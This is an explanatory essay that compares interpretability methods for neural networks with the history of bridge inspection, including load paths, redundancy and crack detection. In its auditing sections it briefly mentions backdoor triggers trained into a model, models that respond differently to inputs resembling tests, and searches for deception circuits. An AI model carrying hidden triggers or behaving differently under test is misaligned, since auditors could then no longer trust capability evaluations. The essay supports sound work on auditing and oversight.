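# Designing AI systems to be inspectable by construction

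## What it means to inspect a bridge or a neural network

An AI system is inspectable by construction if developers design and train it so that an auditor can examine the parts that actually produce its behaviour. The AI systems now in general use were not trained with this aim, so auditors study the finished models with separate tools, an approach that researchers call post-hoc interpretability. The choice between the two approaches matters because nobody writes out the rules that a modern AI model follows. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people design the training procedure but do not choose what the model learns from it.

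The weight of a lorry travels from the deck of a bridge into the beams beneath, along the main girders or trusses, and through the piers to the ground. Engineers call this route the load path. A bridge on eight parallel girders has several such routes, so if one girder cracks, its neighbours can often take over its share. This is an example of redundancy, the ability of a system to keep working after one part fails. A bridge that hangs from a single pair of chains may have very little redundancy. An inspector who knows the load path knows which parts to check first, but can check them only if the designer left room to reach them. The United States made regular bridge inspection a legal duty only after the fatal collapse of the Silver Bridge in 1967.

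Information also takes particular routes through a neural network from input to output. But an engineer draws a bridge's load path before construction, whereas the network's routes emerge from training and somebody has to find them afterwards.

### How a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is represented by a list of numbers, called a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can pick up information about a noun earlier in the sentence. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. The MLP consists of neurons, each of which multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and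 applies a simple function to the sum. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights stay the same after training, while activations change with the input.

Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which all later layers can read. Barez and colleagues write this out as a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector after L layers is

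h(L) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(L) + MLP(L)]

where h(0) is the token's initial vector. A researcher can therefore ask how much each component contributed to the total, although each term also depends on the ones before it. From the final vector the model computes a probability for every possible next token.

Training sets the weights. During pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over a large body of text and compares its predictions with the tokens that came next. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. For example, −ln p is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, and the total arithmetic this takes is the training compute. Developers usually then train the model further, for example by rewarding good answers.

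This procedure does not favour weights that a person can read. A developer who also requires readable weights may have to accept a higher loss for the same compute, or use more compute to reach the same loss. This extra loss or compute is called the interpretability tax.

### Circuits and superposition

The nearest thing in a network to a load path is a circuit, a small set of connected parts that carries out one identifiable task. In the standard example, Barez and colleagues describe how a small transformer, with two layers of attention and no MLPs, predicts that C will follow the sequence A B C A B. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position that holds C also contains information about the B before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer attends to that position and raises the probability of C. When researchers disabled heads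 of this second type, the model became worse at using earlier text to predict later text. Someone who knows the circuit can explain why the model produced C and predict that it will produce Z after X Y Z X Y.

Few circuits in large models are this tidy. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variance. One reason is that many behaviours run along several pathways at once. A second load path makes a bridge safer, but a second pathway in a network can mislead an inspector, who disables one pathway, sees no change and wrongly concludes that it did nothing.

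The neurons themselves present another difficulty. Many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the storage of more concepts than a network has neurons, by overlapping them. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Suppose that two neurons have to store amounts of red, green and blue. Each colour can have its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others:

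- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue: (−1/2, −√3/2)

The first neuron now responds to all three colours, so we can learn little from its activation alone. The two activations together are still enough to identify any mixture of at most two colours. But when all three are present, different mixtures can produce the same activations. A dark red made of only one third red produces (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon pink made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue, so no later part of the network could tell them apart. Superposition is therefore a good trade-off when few concepts are present at once, as in language, where most concepts are absent from most sentences.

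Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic brought the idea to prominence with *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained very small networks and found that these stored concepts in this overlapping way, but warned that it was very unclear how far the result applied to real models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can become polysemantic even in a network with enough neurons to give each concept its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. If two concepts start with one neuron each, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both concepts, but the directions remain at right angles and so do not overlap.

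If the hypothesis is right, it affects the choice between having an auditor try to untangle the overlaps after training and having a designer try to constrain them beforehand. Barez and colleagues attribute superposition to architectures that permit it.

### Reading a finished model

The simplest post-hoc tool is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations. If a probe can tell from the tenth layer whether a sentence is in the past tense, then that layer contains the information, but the model may not use it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may have learned to detect something that correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. Sometimes an overseer only needs to know that the information is present. For instance, simple probes have identified, almost without error,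 the prompts that trigger a hidden behaviour researchers had trained into a model. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by deleting the probe's direction from the activations and measuring how the output changes.

Probes can also miss concepts that a network represents. Shi and colleagues analyze a neuron that stores two concepts, each present independently with probability p, as the first minus the second. A ReLU decoder decodes a positive value as the first concept and a negative value as the second, so it is wrong only when both are present. It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each concept's variance, or about 99% when p is 1%. The best linear probe, which can only scale and shift the neuron's value, recovers half, however rare the concepts are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

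A probe needs a concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts an activation vector h into a much longer list z in which nearly all entries are zero, and from z it rebuilds an approximation ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises activity in the list, and λ sets the balance between them. The hope is that each entry of z will stand for one concept, and many entries are indeed far easier to interpret than single neurons.

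But ĥ is only an approximation. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Shi and colleagues, sparse autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the entries reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Some entries also have gaps that are hard to notice. In one model, an entry for words beginning with S did not activate on "short" because a more specific entry for that word activated instead.

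A label can be convincing, and score well on an automated test of interpretability, without capturing much of what the model learned. Shi and colleagues describe a control experiment in which researchers froze part of the autoencoder at random values and trained only the rest. This version scored 0.87 on such a test, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. The result does not rule out the method, because a different test, which used a known circuit, clearly distinguished trained autoencoders from partly frozen ones.

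*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fidelity gap" for the difference between an explanation and the computation the model actually performs. The smaller the gap, the more faithful the explanation. Experiments that switch off or replace parts of the model narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues point out that the findings are very fine-grained and hard to assemble into an account of the model's overall behaviour.

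Some of the approximation may also be avoidable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and introduces a circuit-tracing method based on that finding. Neurons are part of the model itself, unlike the features in an autoencoder. If this result holds widely, ordinary models are easier to read than discussions of superposition suggest.

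### Putting the explanation on the path

Gao and colleagues call the alternative intrinsic interpretability. They distinguish it from post-hoc work by requiring that the parts people can interpret lie on the critical computation path, so that changing them directly changes the output. A concept bottleneck, which meets this requirement, is a layer that makes predictions pass through variables with human-readable names. In a model that assesses loans, these might include "income" and "existing debt", and changing the value for debt can change the assessment. A probe does not meet the requirement, because the model runs exactly the same without it.

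Passing the test is not enough to make a model transparent, because ordinary neurons also lie on the path and often lack a clear meaning. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse structure does not guarantee a clear meaning, and that the field has no agreed measure of how good a built-in explanation is. The readable parts may also carry only some of the information. To recover lost performance, some designers add a side channel that lets information bypass the named concepts. Gao and colleagues still count these hybrids as intrinsic, while accepting that they give up some fidelity for capability. An auditor has reason to be stricter, because inspecting the named concepts does not reveal what passes through the side channel.

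The two approaches can support each other. Researchers can use post-hoc tools to check whether a readable part does what its name suggests, and a simpler structure can make those tools more accurate. But so far, researchers have tested most intrinsic designs only in small or medium-sized models.

### What an auditor wants to know

An auditor often starts from a particular output and wants to know what caused it. Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims a researcher might make about a concept in a network, each requiring different evidence.

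| Claim | What the researcher has to show |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder predicts the concept better with the activations than without them |
| Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the concept to a stated accuracy |
| Identification | The method finds the concept's own direction |
| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activations |
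| Causal deployment | Changing the concept changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of new interventions |

A successful probe supports the claims in the first two rows. An explanation of what caused an output needs the last two.

An auditor may also have to find out whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as the knowledge to help someone make a weapon. Tests of behaviour can prove that a model has the capability but not that it lacks it, since the testers may have used the wrong prompts, or the model may respond differently to inputs that resemble a test. Barez and colleagues therefore list verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need evidence from inside the model.

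The strength of that evidence depends on how much of the system the auditor examined. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that finds no circuit for deception after examining 30% of a model's computations, though the circuit could be in the other 70%. A similar problem arises when the team searches a sparse autoencoder instead of the model, because the autoencoder is an approximation and can omit a mechanism that the model contains. Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors state exactly what they searched, for example the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, which are estimates of influence on the output. A bridge inspector can use the engineer's drawings to see which parts remain unexamined, but an ordinary neural network has no such drawings. Even the 30% figure assumes a measure of coverage that auditors do not yet have.

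## How inspection rules changed the design of bridges

Bridge rules in the United States allowed designs that depend on a single load path but made them somewhat more expensive to build and much more expensive to own, and engineers mostly stopped choosing them. Some people hope inspection duties will have a similar effect on how developers build AI systems. The American rules did less to give inspectors access to critical parts, a problem Britain tackled more directly.

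### The Silver Bridge

The Silver Bridge opened in 1928 and carried a road over the Ohio River at Point Pleasant, West Virginia. Its designer, J. E. Greiner, had planned a conventional suspension bridge with wire cables. Griggs (2022), in *Silver Bridge Failure 1967 (aka Point Pleasant Bridge)*, recounts how the American Bridge Company persuaded Greiner and the owners that steel chains would be safe and cheaper. Each link of the chains was a pair of eyebars, flat bars 2 inches thick and 12 inches wide with a hole, or eye, at each end. An 11-inch pin through the eyes joined each pair to the next. Earlier chain bridges had more bars in each link. On three bridges in Pittsburgh that used the same company's eyebars, the links alternated between eight bars and nine. With a stronger, heat-treated steel, the company needed only two for the Silver Bridge.

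At about 5 p.m. on 15 December 1967, one eyebar broke. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence in *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge*. The lower half of the eye cracked through, the upper half tore, and the other bar of the pair slipped off the pin. The towers stood on rocker seats and could not stay upright once the chain broke. Within about a minute, the towers, the 700-foot centre span and both side spans had fallen. Thirty-one vehicles fell with the bridge, and 46 people died.

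The break began at a small crack on the inside surface of the eye. Corrosion and stress had enlarged it over almost forty years, in ways that engineers in 1927 did not know could affect this kind of steel in ordinary rural conditions. Inspectors examined the bridge in 1955, 1961 and 1965 and judged it safe, but they could see only the outer surfaces of the bars. The NTSB concluded that no inspection method then available could have detected the crack unless someone took the joint apart, which the West Virginia Department of Transportation calls "a practical impossibility" in *Silver Bridge*. More frequent inspections of the same kind would not have prevented the collapse.

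In 1903, according to Griggs, a panel of engineers considering designs for the Manhattan Bridge in New York preferred chains to wire cables, partly because inspectors could reach every part of a chain. On the Silver Bridge, however, inspectors could reach the outside of every bar but not the surface where the crack grew.

The investigators also criticised the use of only two bars per link. Once one bar broke, the chain was certain to fail, whereas a chain with three or more bars per link might have survived. Engineers could not assure the public that a sister bridge at St. Marys was safe from the same kind of failure, so the authorities closed and demolished it.

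### From the 1968 Act to hands-on inspection

Congress responded with the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1968, which required the Secretary of Transportation to set national standards for bridge inspection. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) adopted the first standards in April 1971, requiring an inspection at least every two years for bridges longer than 20 feet. At first the standards covered only highways that received federal aid, but in 1978 Congress extended them to bridges on all public roads, according to the FHWA's *National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2022).

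A second reform addressed the steel itself. In 1978 the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which writes the national design specifications, published a fracture control plan for steel bridges. It applied to fracture-critical members, the steel parts in tension whose failure would probably bring down all or part of a bridge. Connor, Frank and colleagues (2015), in *Are You Sure That's Fracture Critical?*, write that the present plan depends on three things: material and design, fabrication and shop inspection, and inspection in the field.

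Before the plan, designers checked that a part in tension would not stretch permanently under load, but the specifications required little toughness, which is a steel's resistance to fracture once it has a crack. The plan required tougher steel and restricted risky welds and details. In brittle steel, a crack can cause a fracture while it is still too small to find. Tougher steel tolerates a larger crack, which gives inspectors more time to find it.

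The fracture-critical category excludes some parts that a bridge needs to stay up. The span of a simple truss would probably fall without the sloping post at its end, but the post is not fracture-critical because it is always in compression, and parts in compression fail by yielding or buckling rather than by crack growth.

Field inspection remained weak until another bridge collapsed. On 28 June 1983, a 100-foot span of the Mianus River Bridge, which carried Interstate 95 through Greenwich, Connecticut, fell 70 feet into the river, killing three people. Pin-and-hanger assemblies had held up two corners of the span. In each assembly, two steel plates called hangers connected a pin in the span to a pin in the neighbouring girder. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation H-84-40 through -54* (1984) describes how rust pushed one hanger off its lower pin, shifting all of that corner's weight to the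 other hanger. The joint held for some time, but the extra load started a fatigue crack in the upper pin, and eventually the end of the pin broke off.

The second hanger had delayed the collapse, but nobody used that time to prevent it. Nine months before the collapse, inspectors had given the alignment of the bridge's members a rating that meant "as good as new". In *Safety Recommendation H-84-56* (1984), the NTSB calculated that inspectors spent about 12 hours every two years on a bridge 2,656 feet long with 464 bearings, and called the inspection cursory. It attributed the collapse to deficiencies in Connecticut's inspection and maintenance.

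In 1987 Congress added special procedures for fracture-critical members to the national programme. The resulting rules required inspectors to examine each one from within arm's length at least every 24 months.

### Why fracture-critical bridges became expensive to own

Arm's-length inspection takes a lot of organisation. As STRUCTURE magazine describes it, a maintenance crew closes lanes, a special truck may lower the inspector beneath the deck, and rail staff control access if the bridge crosses a railway. The inspector cleans the critical areas, looks for cracks and marks the tip of each one so the next inspector can see whether it has grown.

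Such inspections cost up to five times as much as ordinary ones, according to the National Academies' *Fracture-Critical System Analysis for Steel Bridges* (2018). Purdue University's *In service inspection frequency for non load path redundant bridges* notes that some owners spend a large part of their inspection budget on comparatively few fracture-critical bridges. Closing lanes for inspections also costs the public money. The Transportation Pooled Fund's *Member-level Redundancy in Built-up Steel Members* cites a Texas transport department estimate of about $11,000 an hour for one urban lane. At that rate, closing two lanes for six hours costs $132,000.

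The expense also recurs. Before 2022, owners of ordinary bridges could ask the FHWA to extend the interval between routine inspections to 48 months, but the 24-month limit for fracture-critical members had no exceptions. A bridge with a 75-year life would need about 37 hands-on inspections. The extra cost at the start is modest by comparison, at 5 to 10% of the cost of fabricating the steel, according to Connor and colleagues. They warn designers that the inspections greatly increase a bridge's lifetime cost. The design specifications also favor redundancy, through a multiplier on the loads that a bridge must carry. According to the National Academies, the multiplier can be as low as 0.95 for a redundant structure and as high as 1.05 for a non-redundant one.

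Engineers turned to bridges with more girders. The Engineering Management Institute's podcast episode *Structural Redundancy in Steel Bridges* links the spread of designs with four or more girders to a period when multiple load paths were the only form of redundancy engineers could rely on. According to the Virginia Tech study *Redundancy Evaluation of Fracture Critical Bridges*, the 24-month inspections raised lifetime costs so much that fracture-critical designs became uneconomical.

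The inspection rules cannot have started the move away from non-redundant bridges on their own. Kelley Rehm, who managed AASHTO's bridge programme, said in ENR's *Engineers Await Tragedy's Inevitable Impacts*, published after the I-35W bridge collapsed in Minneapolis in 2007, that designers had stopped building such bridges in the early 1970s. In the 1960s they had favoured light, cheap bridges with few members. By this account, the shift began before the fracture control plan existed and well before Congress ordered special inspections. The Silver Bridge collapse had probably changed engineers' minds already, and the later rules gave owners a lasting financial reason not to go back.

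Practice abroad suggests that American policy did affect bridge design. The National Academies found no fracture-critical category in foreign design codes. An FHWA team that studied bridges in other industrialised countries reported in 2001 that engineers there used two-girder bridges extensively and considered them safe and cost-effective. Better steel therefore cannot explain why Americans avoided two-girder bridges. The comparison is imperfect, since American engineers had also lived through the Silver Bridge disaster and might have been more cautious without any rule.

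Many of the older bridges are still standing. Heavy Duty Trucking (2013) reported an Associated Press count of 20,808 fracture-critical bridges among more than 607,000, or about 3.4%. A fracture-critical bridge built before 1978 stays in this count until its owner replaces or reclassifies it, so the count does not measure how many were built later.

### Load-path, structural and internal redundancy

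Suppose a bridge has four parallel girders that each carry a quarter of the load. If one breaks, the other three must carry a third each on average, which is a third more than before. In practice the nearest girders take most of the extra load, and the deck has to be strong enough to transfer it to them. If one girder broke on a two-girder bridge, the other would have to carry the whole load, twice its former share, with half the deck hanging out to one side.

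The four-girder bridge has load-path redundancy. In 1970 engineers found an almost completely fractured girder on the Yellow Mill Pond bridge in Connecticut, a multi-girder bridge that continued to carry traffic. Under *Inspection of Nonredundant Steel Tension Members* (Hartmann, 2022), a memorandum to FHWA staff, a bridge with at least three main load-carrying members counts as redundant without further analysis.

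Structural redundancy comes from how the parts of a bridge work together. If a two-girder bridge runs continuously over several piers and one girder cracks in the middle of a span, the two broken ends can still project from their piers like brackets. The deck and bracing may also carry load across to the other girder. If a span rests on one support at each end, the adjacent spans do not help hold it up.

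Internal redundancy exists within a single member. Builders once made large girders by riveting or bolting together many separate plates, and a crack that runs through one plate may stop at its edge. Welding joins the plates into continuous steel, through which a crack can spread. Lloyd's *Internal Redundancy of Mechanically-Fastened Steel Built-Up Axially-Loaded Members* reports five severe fracture tests on full-size tension members, one with a weld in the path of the running crack. Hartmann cites research of this kind as showing that bolted and riveted sections can stop a fracture from spreading.

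For decades the rules recognized mainly load-path redundancy. In 2012 the FHWA began to accept analysis showing that a whole bridge would survive a fracture, and in 2022 it added system redundancy and internal redundancy to the national standards. System redundancy, which covers what engineers had called structural redundancy, means that a main member can fracture completely at one location without causing any part of the bridge to collapse. The definition of internal redundancy adds the condition that normal inspection procedures must be able to find the broken component. The Mianus joint would not have met this condition, because it kept carrying load on one hanger while nobody noticed the loss of the other.

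### Fractured bridges that stayed up

Many engineers think that the rules overshot. The definition of a fracture-critical member assumes that the bridge would probably fall if the member broke, but most bridges that have suffered such a break did not fall. The National Academies cite a survey from 2005 that found only two collapses of this kind in the previous 50 years. They also list bridges that survived severe damage, including these:

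| Year | Bridge | Damage | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Lafayette Bridge, Minnesota | A main girder of a two-girder bridge fractured completely | The bridge remained serviceable |
| 1976 | Neville Island Bridge, Pennsylvania | One of two girders fractured in the middle of the centre span | Traffic continued until a tugboat captain saw the break |
| 2000 | Hoan Bridge, Wisconsin | Two of three girders failed | The deck sagged 4 feet but did not fall |
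| 2003 | US 422 bridge, Pennsylvania | A crack severed the bottom flange of a girder on a two-girder bridge | The bridge carried traffic with the fracture |
| 2013 | Mathews Bridge, Florida | A ship severed several truss members, including a bottom chord | The bridge did not visibly sag any further |

Researchers have also deliberately damaged a two-girder bridge on Interstate 40 in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Before it was demolished, they cut through one girder with a torch at the middle of the centre span. The bridge sank 11/16 of an inch under its own weight and another half inch when they parked an 82,000-pound truck over the cut.

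That test was gentler than a real fracture, because the researchers supported the girder during the cut and then released it slowly. When a member snaps, the bridge drops and bounces, so the stress in the remaining parts briefly exceeds its final level. Engineers measure the excess with a dynamic amplification factor:

DA = (σ_max − σ_final) / σ_final

where σ_max is the peak stress and σ_final the stress after the bridge has settled. If the bridge behaved like a weight on a spring, the factor would be 1 and the peak would be twice the final stress. Most of the studies that the National Academies reviewed put it below 0.5. In a full-scale test on a Texas bridge with two box-shaped girders, researchers measured about 0.3.

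These results weaken the assumption that a fracture normally means collapse, but they do not count against the whole plan. Several of the fractures in the table began at poor welds or details, which the rules on materials and fabrication are meant to prevent. Connor and colleagues knew of no failure in a fracture-critical member built to the plan. But these members had better steel, better welds and more frequent inspections all at once, so it is impossible to tell from that record how much the inspections contributed. Critics object mostly to the lifelong inspections.

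Designers sometimes added to the burden by labeling too many parts fracture-critical. Connor and colleagues describe bridges whose engineers gave that label to cross-beams three feet apart or less, so close together that losing one could hardly bring down the roadway. The official commentary on the welding code warns designers not to use the plan "as a crutch 'to be safe'".

The FHWA responded by letting owners reclassify a member if they can show by analysis that the bridge does not depend on it. An engineer builds a detailed computer model of the bridge, removes the member and calculates how the load moves. The National Academies proposed checking that the bridge would survive the shock of the break and then carry traffic safely for as long as the damage might go unnoticed. They developed the method on models of five real bridges, using field data from each.

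A successful analysis can exempt owners from the special hands-on inspections, but Hartmann then requires them to identify the members on the alternative load path, inspect them, and repeat the assessment if those members deteriorate beyond a stated point. Reviewers also check whether the claim of system redundancy depends on the absence of certain details, such as pin-and-hanger connections, which failed at the Mianus River, and non-redundant eyebars, which failed at Point Pleasant.

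A bridge can survive a fracture and still fail an evaluation of its redundancy. *Redundancy Evaluation of Fracture Critical Bridges* tested a reclassification method on two bridges. The one with two box-shaped girders resisted collapse in two of three loading scenarios and passed. The three-girder Hoan Bridge failed at the first step, a check of whether people on or near the damaged bridge would notice the deformation. Yet under the FHWA's threshold, a bridge with three main girders now counts as redundant without any analysis. Two of the Hoan Bridge's girders had failed in the same event, so it had less protection than its number of girders suggested. The same applies to other parallel parts that share a weakness.

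In 2022 the FHWA replaced the term "fracture-critical member" with "nonredundant steel tension member", partly because people outside the field often misunderstood the old term. Commenters on the new rule had pointed out that the old term made sound bridges seem dangerous.

### Designing for access

A redundant bridge can still have defects that inspectors can't see. On the Mianus River bridge, a steel plate called a pin cap covered the end of each pin and much of the rust behind it. The American Institute of Steel Construction had printed this standard detail in its manual, almost unchanged, since 1934. In *Safety Recommendation H-84-57* (1984), the NTSB pointed out that a connection with a turned bolt and nut would have left the joint visible, and that inspectors are more likely to examine connections they can see and reach. It asked the institute to consider removing the detail from the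 manual or attaching conditions to its use.

Inspectors could have found this damage, unlike the crack in the Silver Bridge. The NTSB concluded that they could have cleaned out the rust, measured the position of the hangers or drilled holes in the caps. But the bridge's designers had not planned for these checks, and even in 1984 inspectability was not a prominent goal of bridge design. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FHWA require the design of every bridge receiving federal aid to include an analysis of inspectability and maintainability. It also wanted state inspectors to review the plans for a new bridge before construction and to survey the finished structure.

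A clause on inspectability in AASHTO's current design specifications requires designers to provide ladders, walkways or access holes where inspectors have no other practical way to reach a part. Where practical, designers must also leave room for inspectors to enter box-shaped members and to reach surfaces that move against each other. The words "where practical" give designers considerable discretion.

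Britain was stricter about post-tensioned concrete bridges. To build them, workers thread steel cables called tendons through ducts in the concrete, pull them tight and often fill the ducts with grout to keep out water. If the grout leaves gaps, the tendons can rust where nobody can see them. *Durability of Post-Tensioned Tendons on Road Bridges in the UK* traces the first signs of trouble to the 1960s, when two footbridges collapsed under their own weight. In the early 1970s, engineers drilled into the ducts of a cracked road bridge and found gaps and water. Later investigators found gaps in the grout of other bridges that showed no outward sign of a problem.

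On 4 December 1985 the 32-year-old Ynys-y-Gwas bridge in Wales collapsed. *Ynysygwas Bridge load test to failure on the upstream edge beam* (Woodward, 1989) reports that it fell apparently without warning and left only its edge beams in place. Nobody was hurt. The bridge consisted of short concrete segments with thin mortar between them. According to the Bridge Failure Database's *Ynys-y-Gwas Bridge in West Glamorgan*, the mortar let moisture, salt and oxygen reach the tendons, which corroded at the joints.

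The Department of Transport announced on 25 September 1992 that it would commission no new bridges with grouted tendons until new standards were ready. Hansard (1993), the record of debates in Parliament, shows that the halt covered every form of the design and that officials reviewed each bridge already being designed. Existing bridges of this type had to be inspected, and the department issued guidance on organising the inspections in *Post-tensioned Concrete Bridges* (1993). American owners could keep building fracture-critical bridges if they paid for the inspections, whereas in Britain a public client would not, for a time, buy a design whose critical parts inspectors could not see.

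Half-joints are also hard to inspect. At a half-joint, the notched end of one section of a concrete deck rests on a ledge that projects from the next. The ledge is hard to see, and water and road salt leak onto it. On 30 September 2006, part of the de la Concorde overpass in Laval, near Montreal, collapsed and killed five people. A crack had spread inside the thick concrete slab that supported a half-joint, and the slab failed. Designers now generally avoid half-joints in new bridges and prefer decks that run continuously over the piers, which removes the hidden ledge and gives the bridge structural redundancy.

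## How engineers set inspection intervals, and what inspections miss

For an inspection to be useful, inspectors need access to the part, and damage must stay detectable for longer than the gap between inspections. Otherwise, a part that seems sound at one inspection can break before the next. Engineers who design for damage tolerance therefore assume that a part contains a crack and calculate how long the crack will take to grow from the shortest length an inspector can detect to the critical length, at which the part breaks. This period is the inspection window, and the gap between inspections has to be shorter. US guidance for military airframes, for example, sets the gap at half the calculated growth time, which leaves a margin for error.

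### How fast a crack grows

Each lorry that crosses a steel bridge stretches the steel slightly, and an existing crack may lengthen by a tiny amount. Paul Paris and Fazil Erdogan published an analysis of this growth in 1963. Bridge engineers still learn the resulting equation, Paris' law, from manuals such as the one by Russo, Mertz and colleagues (2016), *Design and Evaluation of Steel Bridges for Fatigue and Fracture*:

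da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

Here a is the length of the crack, N is the number of load cycles, and C and m are constants that engineers measure for the material. ΔK is the range of the stress intensity, which expresses how strongly each cycle loads the tip of the crack. For a crack that runs in from the edge of a plate,

ΔK = YΔσ√(πa)

where Δσ is the change in stress during a cycle and Y depends on the shape of the crack and the plate. A longer crack has a larger ΔK, so it grows faster.

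For structural steel, m is about 3. If Y and Δσ stay constant, we can collect all the constants into one, B = C(YΔσ√π)³, and the law becomes da/dN = Ba^(3/2). Integrating from the detectable length a_d to the critical length a_c gives the number of cycles in the window:

N = (2/B)(1/√a_d − 1/√a_c)

Suppose the critical length is 50 mm. The second bracket is 0.200 − 0.141 = 0.059 for an inspector who can find cracks only once they reach 25 mm, and 0.447 − 0.141 = 0.306 for one who can find them at 5 mm. Finding cracks at 5 mm makes the window 5.2 times as long, because most of the time a crack takes to reach the critical length passes while it is still short.

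Engineers convert cycles into years using the average number of trucks a day. If the shorter window lasts one year and inspectors come every two years, there is an even chance that no visit falls within it. The longer window lasts just over five years and includes at least two visits.

Redundancy extends the window past the part's failure. If the other girders can hold up the bridge for two more years, the one-year window becomes three years, and a broken girder is easier to notice than a 25 mm crack. But the surviving girders now carry more load, on average a third more on a four-girder bridge. Crack growth depends on the cube of the stress range, so any cracks in them grow about 2.4 times as fast. On a two-girder bridge that survives on one girder, the factor is eight. The extra time is limited, and it helps only if somebody inspects the bridge, as the Mianus River collapse showed.

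American regulators based the 24-month limit for fracture-critical members on experience and engineering judgement rather than deriving it in this way, according to *A Potential Framework for Exploiting the Benefits of High-Toughness Steel*, by Sherman, Collins and Connor. The paper proposes calculating the interval for each design from its loads, its steel and the odds of finding a crack. Some rules now take account of differences between bridges. According to TxDOT's *Extended Inspection Interval*, Texas allows up to 48 months between inspections for steel bridges built since 1979 under a fracture control plan, provided that their non-redundant members have no history of fatigue cracks and no pin-and-hanger assemblies, among other conditions.

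### How many cracks inspectors find

The calculation treats the detectable length as a single number, but inspectors sometimes miss long cracks and find short ones. The FHWA's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (Moore, Phares and colleagues, 2001) was the first complete study of visual inspection since the national standards took effect thirty years earlier. In the study, 49 state inspectors with identical tools carried out ten tasks under observation at seven bridges in Virginia and Pennsylvania.

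In routine inspections, inspectors rated each part's condition from 0 to 9. On average, they gave the same part four or five different ratings. The researchers used a statistical model to predict that only 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average. The more thorough inspections, which agencies often order to find small defects, did little better. Only 3.9% of weld inspections correctly identified signs of a crack. The results correlated with the inspectors' comfort at heights, their use of a flashlight and the time they took.

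Researchers at Purdue University later measured how detection depends on crack length (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019, *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*). They built a frame that imitated a three-girder bridge and hung steel specimens from it about 25 feet above the ground. Thirty working inspectors each spent about four hours examining the 147 painted specimens from a lift. The specimens contained 70 cracks between half an inch and 5⅜ inches long.

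| Measure | Average | Range among inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks found, out of 70 | 46 (65%) | 22 to 60 (31 to 86%) |
| False reports of cracks | 90 | 14 to 268 |

A crack one inch long had a 50% chance of detection, and the chance did not reach 90% until a crack was 5½ inches long. Detection fell very slightly with each year of an inspector's experience. Many inspectors told the researchers that they had rarely seen a real fatigue crack. Eleven inspectors also tried inspecting from the ground, as in a routine inspection, and found 4% of the cracks on average, although some cracks were impossible to see from there. The results from the lift are much better than the 3.9% in the FHWA study, but the tasks differed because the Purdue inspectors knew that their job was to find cracks.

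By these figures, the inspector with the shorter window in the worked example has only an even chance of finding the crack when the window opens at 25 mm (about one inch). A 90% chance requires a crack of about 140 mm, by which time a part with a critical length of 50 mm would already have broken. Designers can respond by choosing tougher steel. In tests that Sherman and colleagues cite, one high-performance steel could tolerate cracks 20 times as large as a steel that barely met the specification. Tougher steel helps most where inspectors find only long cracks. Doubling the critical length to 100 mm lengthens the window by 71% if detection starts at 25 mm, but by only 14% if it starts at 5 mm.

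Repeated visits find fewer cracks than the average detection rate implies. If every visit had an independent 65% chance of finding a crack, two visits would miss 12% of cracks and three would miss 4%. But all 30 inspectors at Purdue missed three of the cracks, including one 3¼ inches long. Some cracks are hard for everyone to see, so sending another inspector with the same training and flashlight does little to help find them.

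### The design error on I-35W

Damage tolerance also assumes the part was strong enough when it was new. On 1 August 2007 the main span of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis fell into the Mississippi, killing 13 people and injuring 145. The NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008) traces the collapse to gusset plates, the flat steel plates that hold a truss's members together at the joints. The plates that failed were half an inch thick, but should have been one inch thick, according to MPR News' *NTSB investigators surprised by what they found* (2008).

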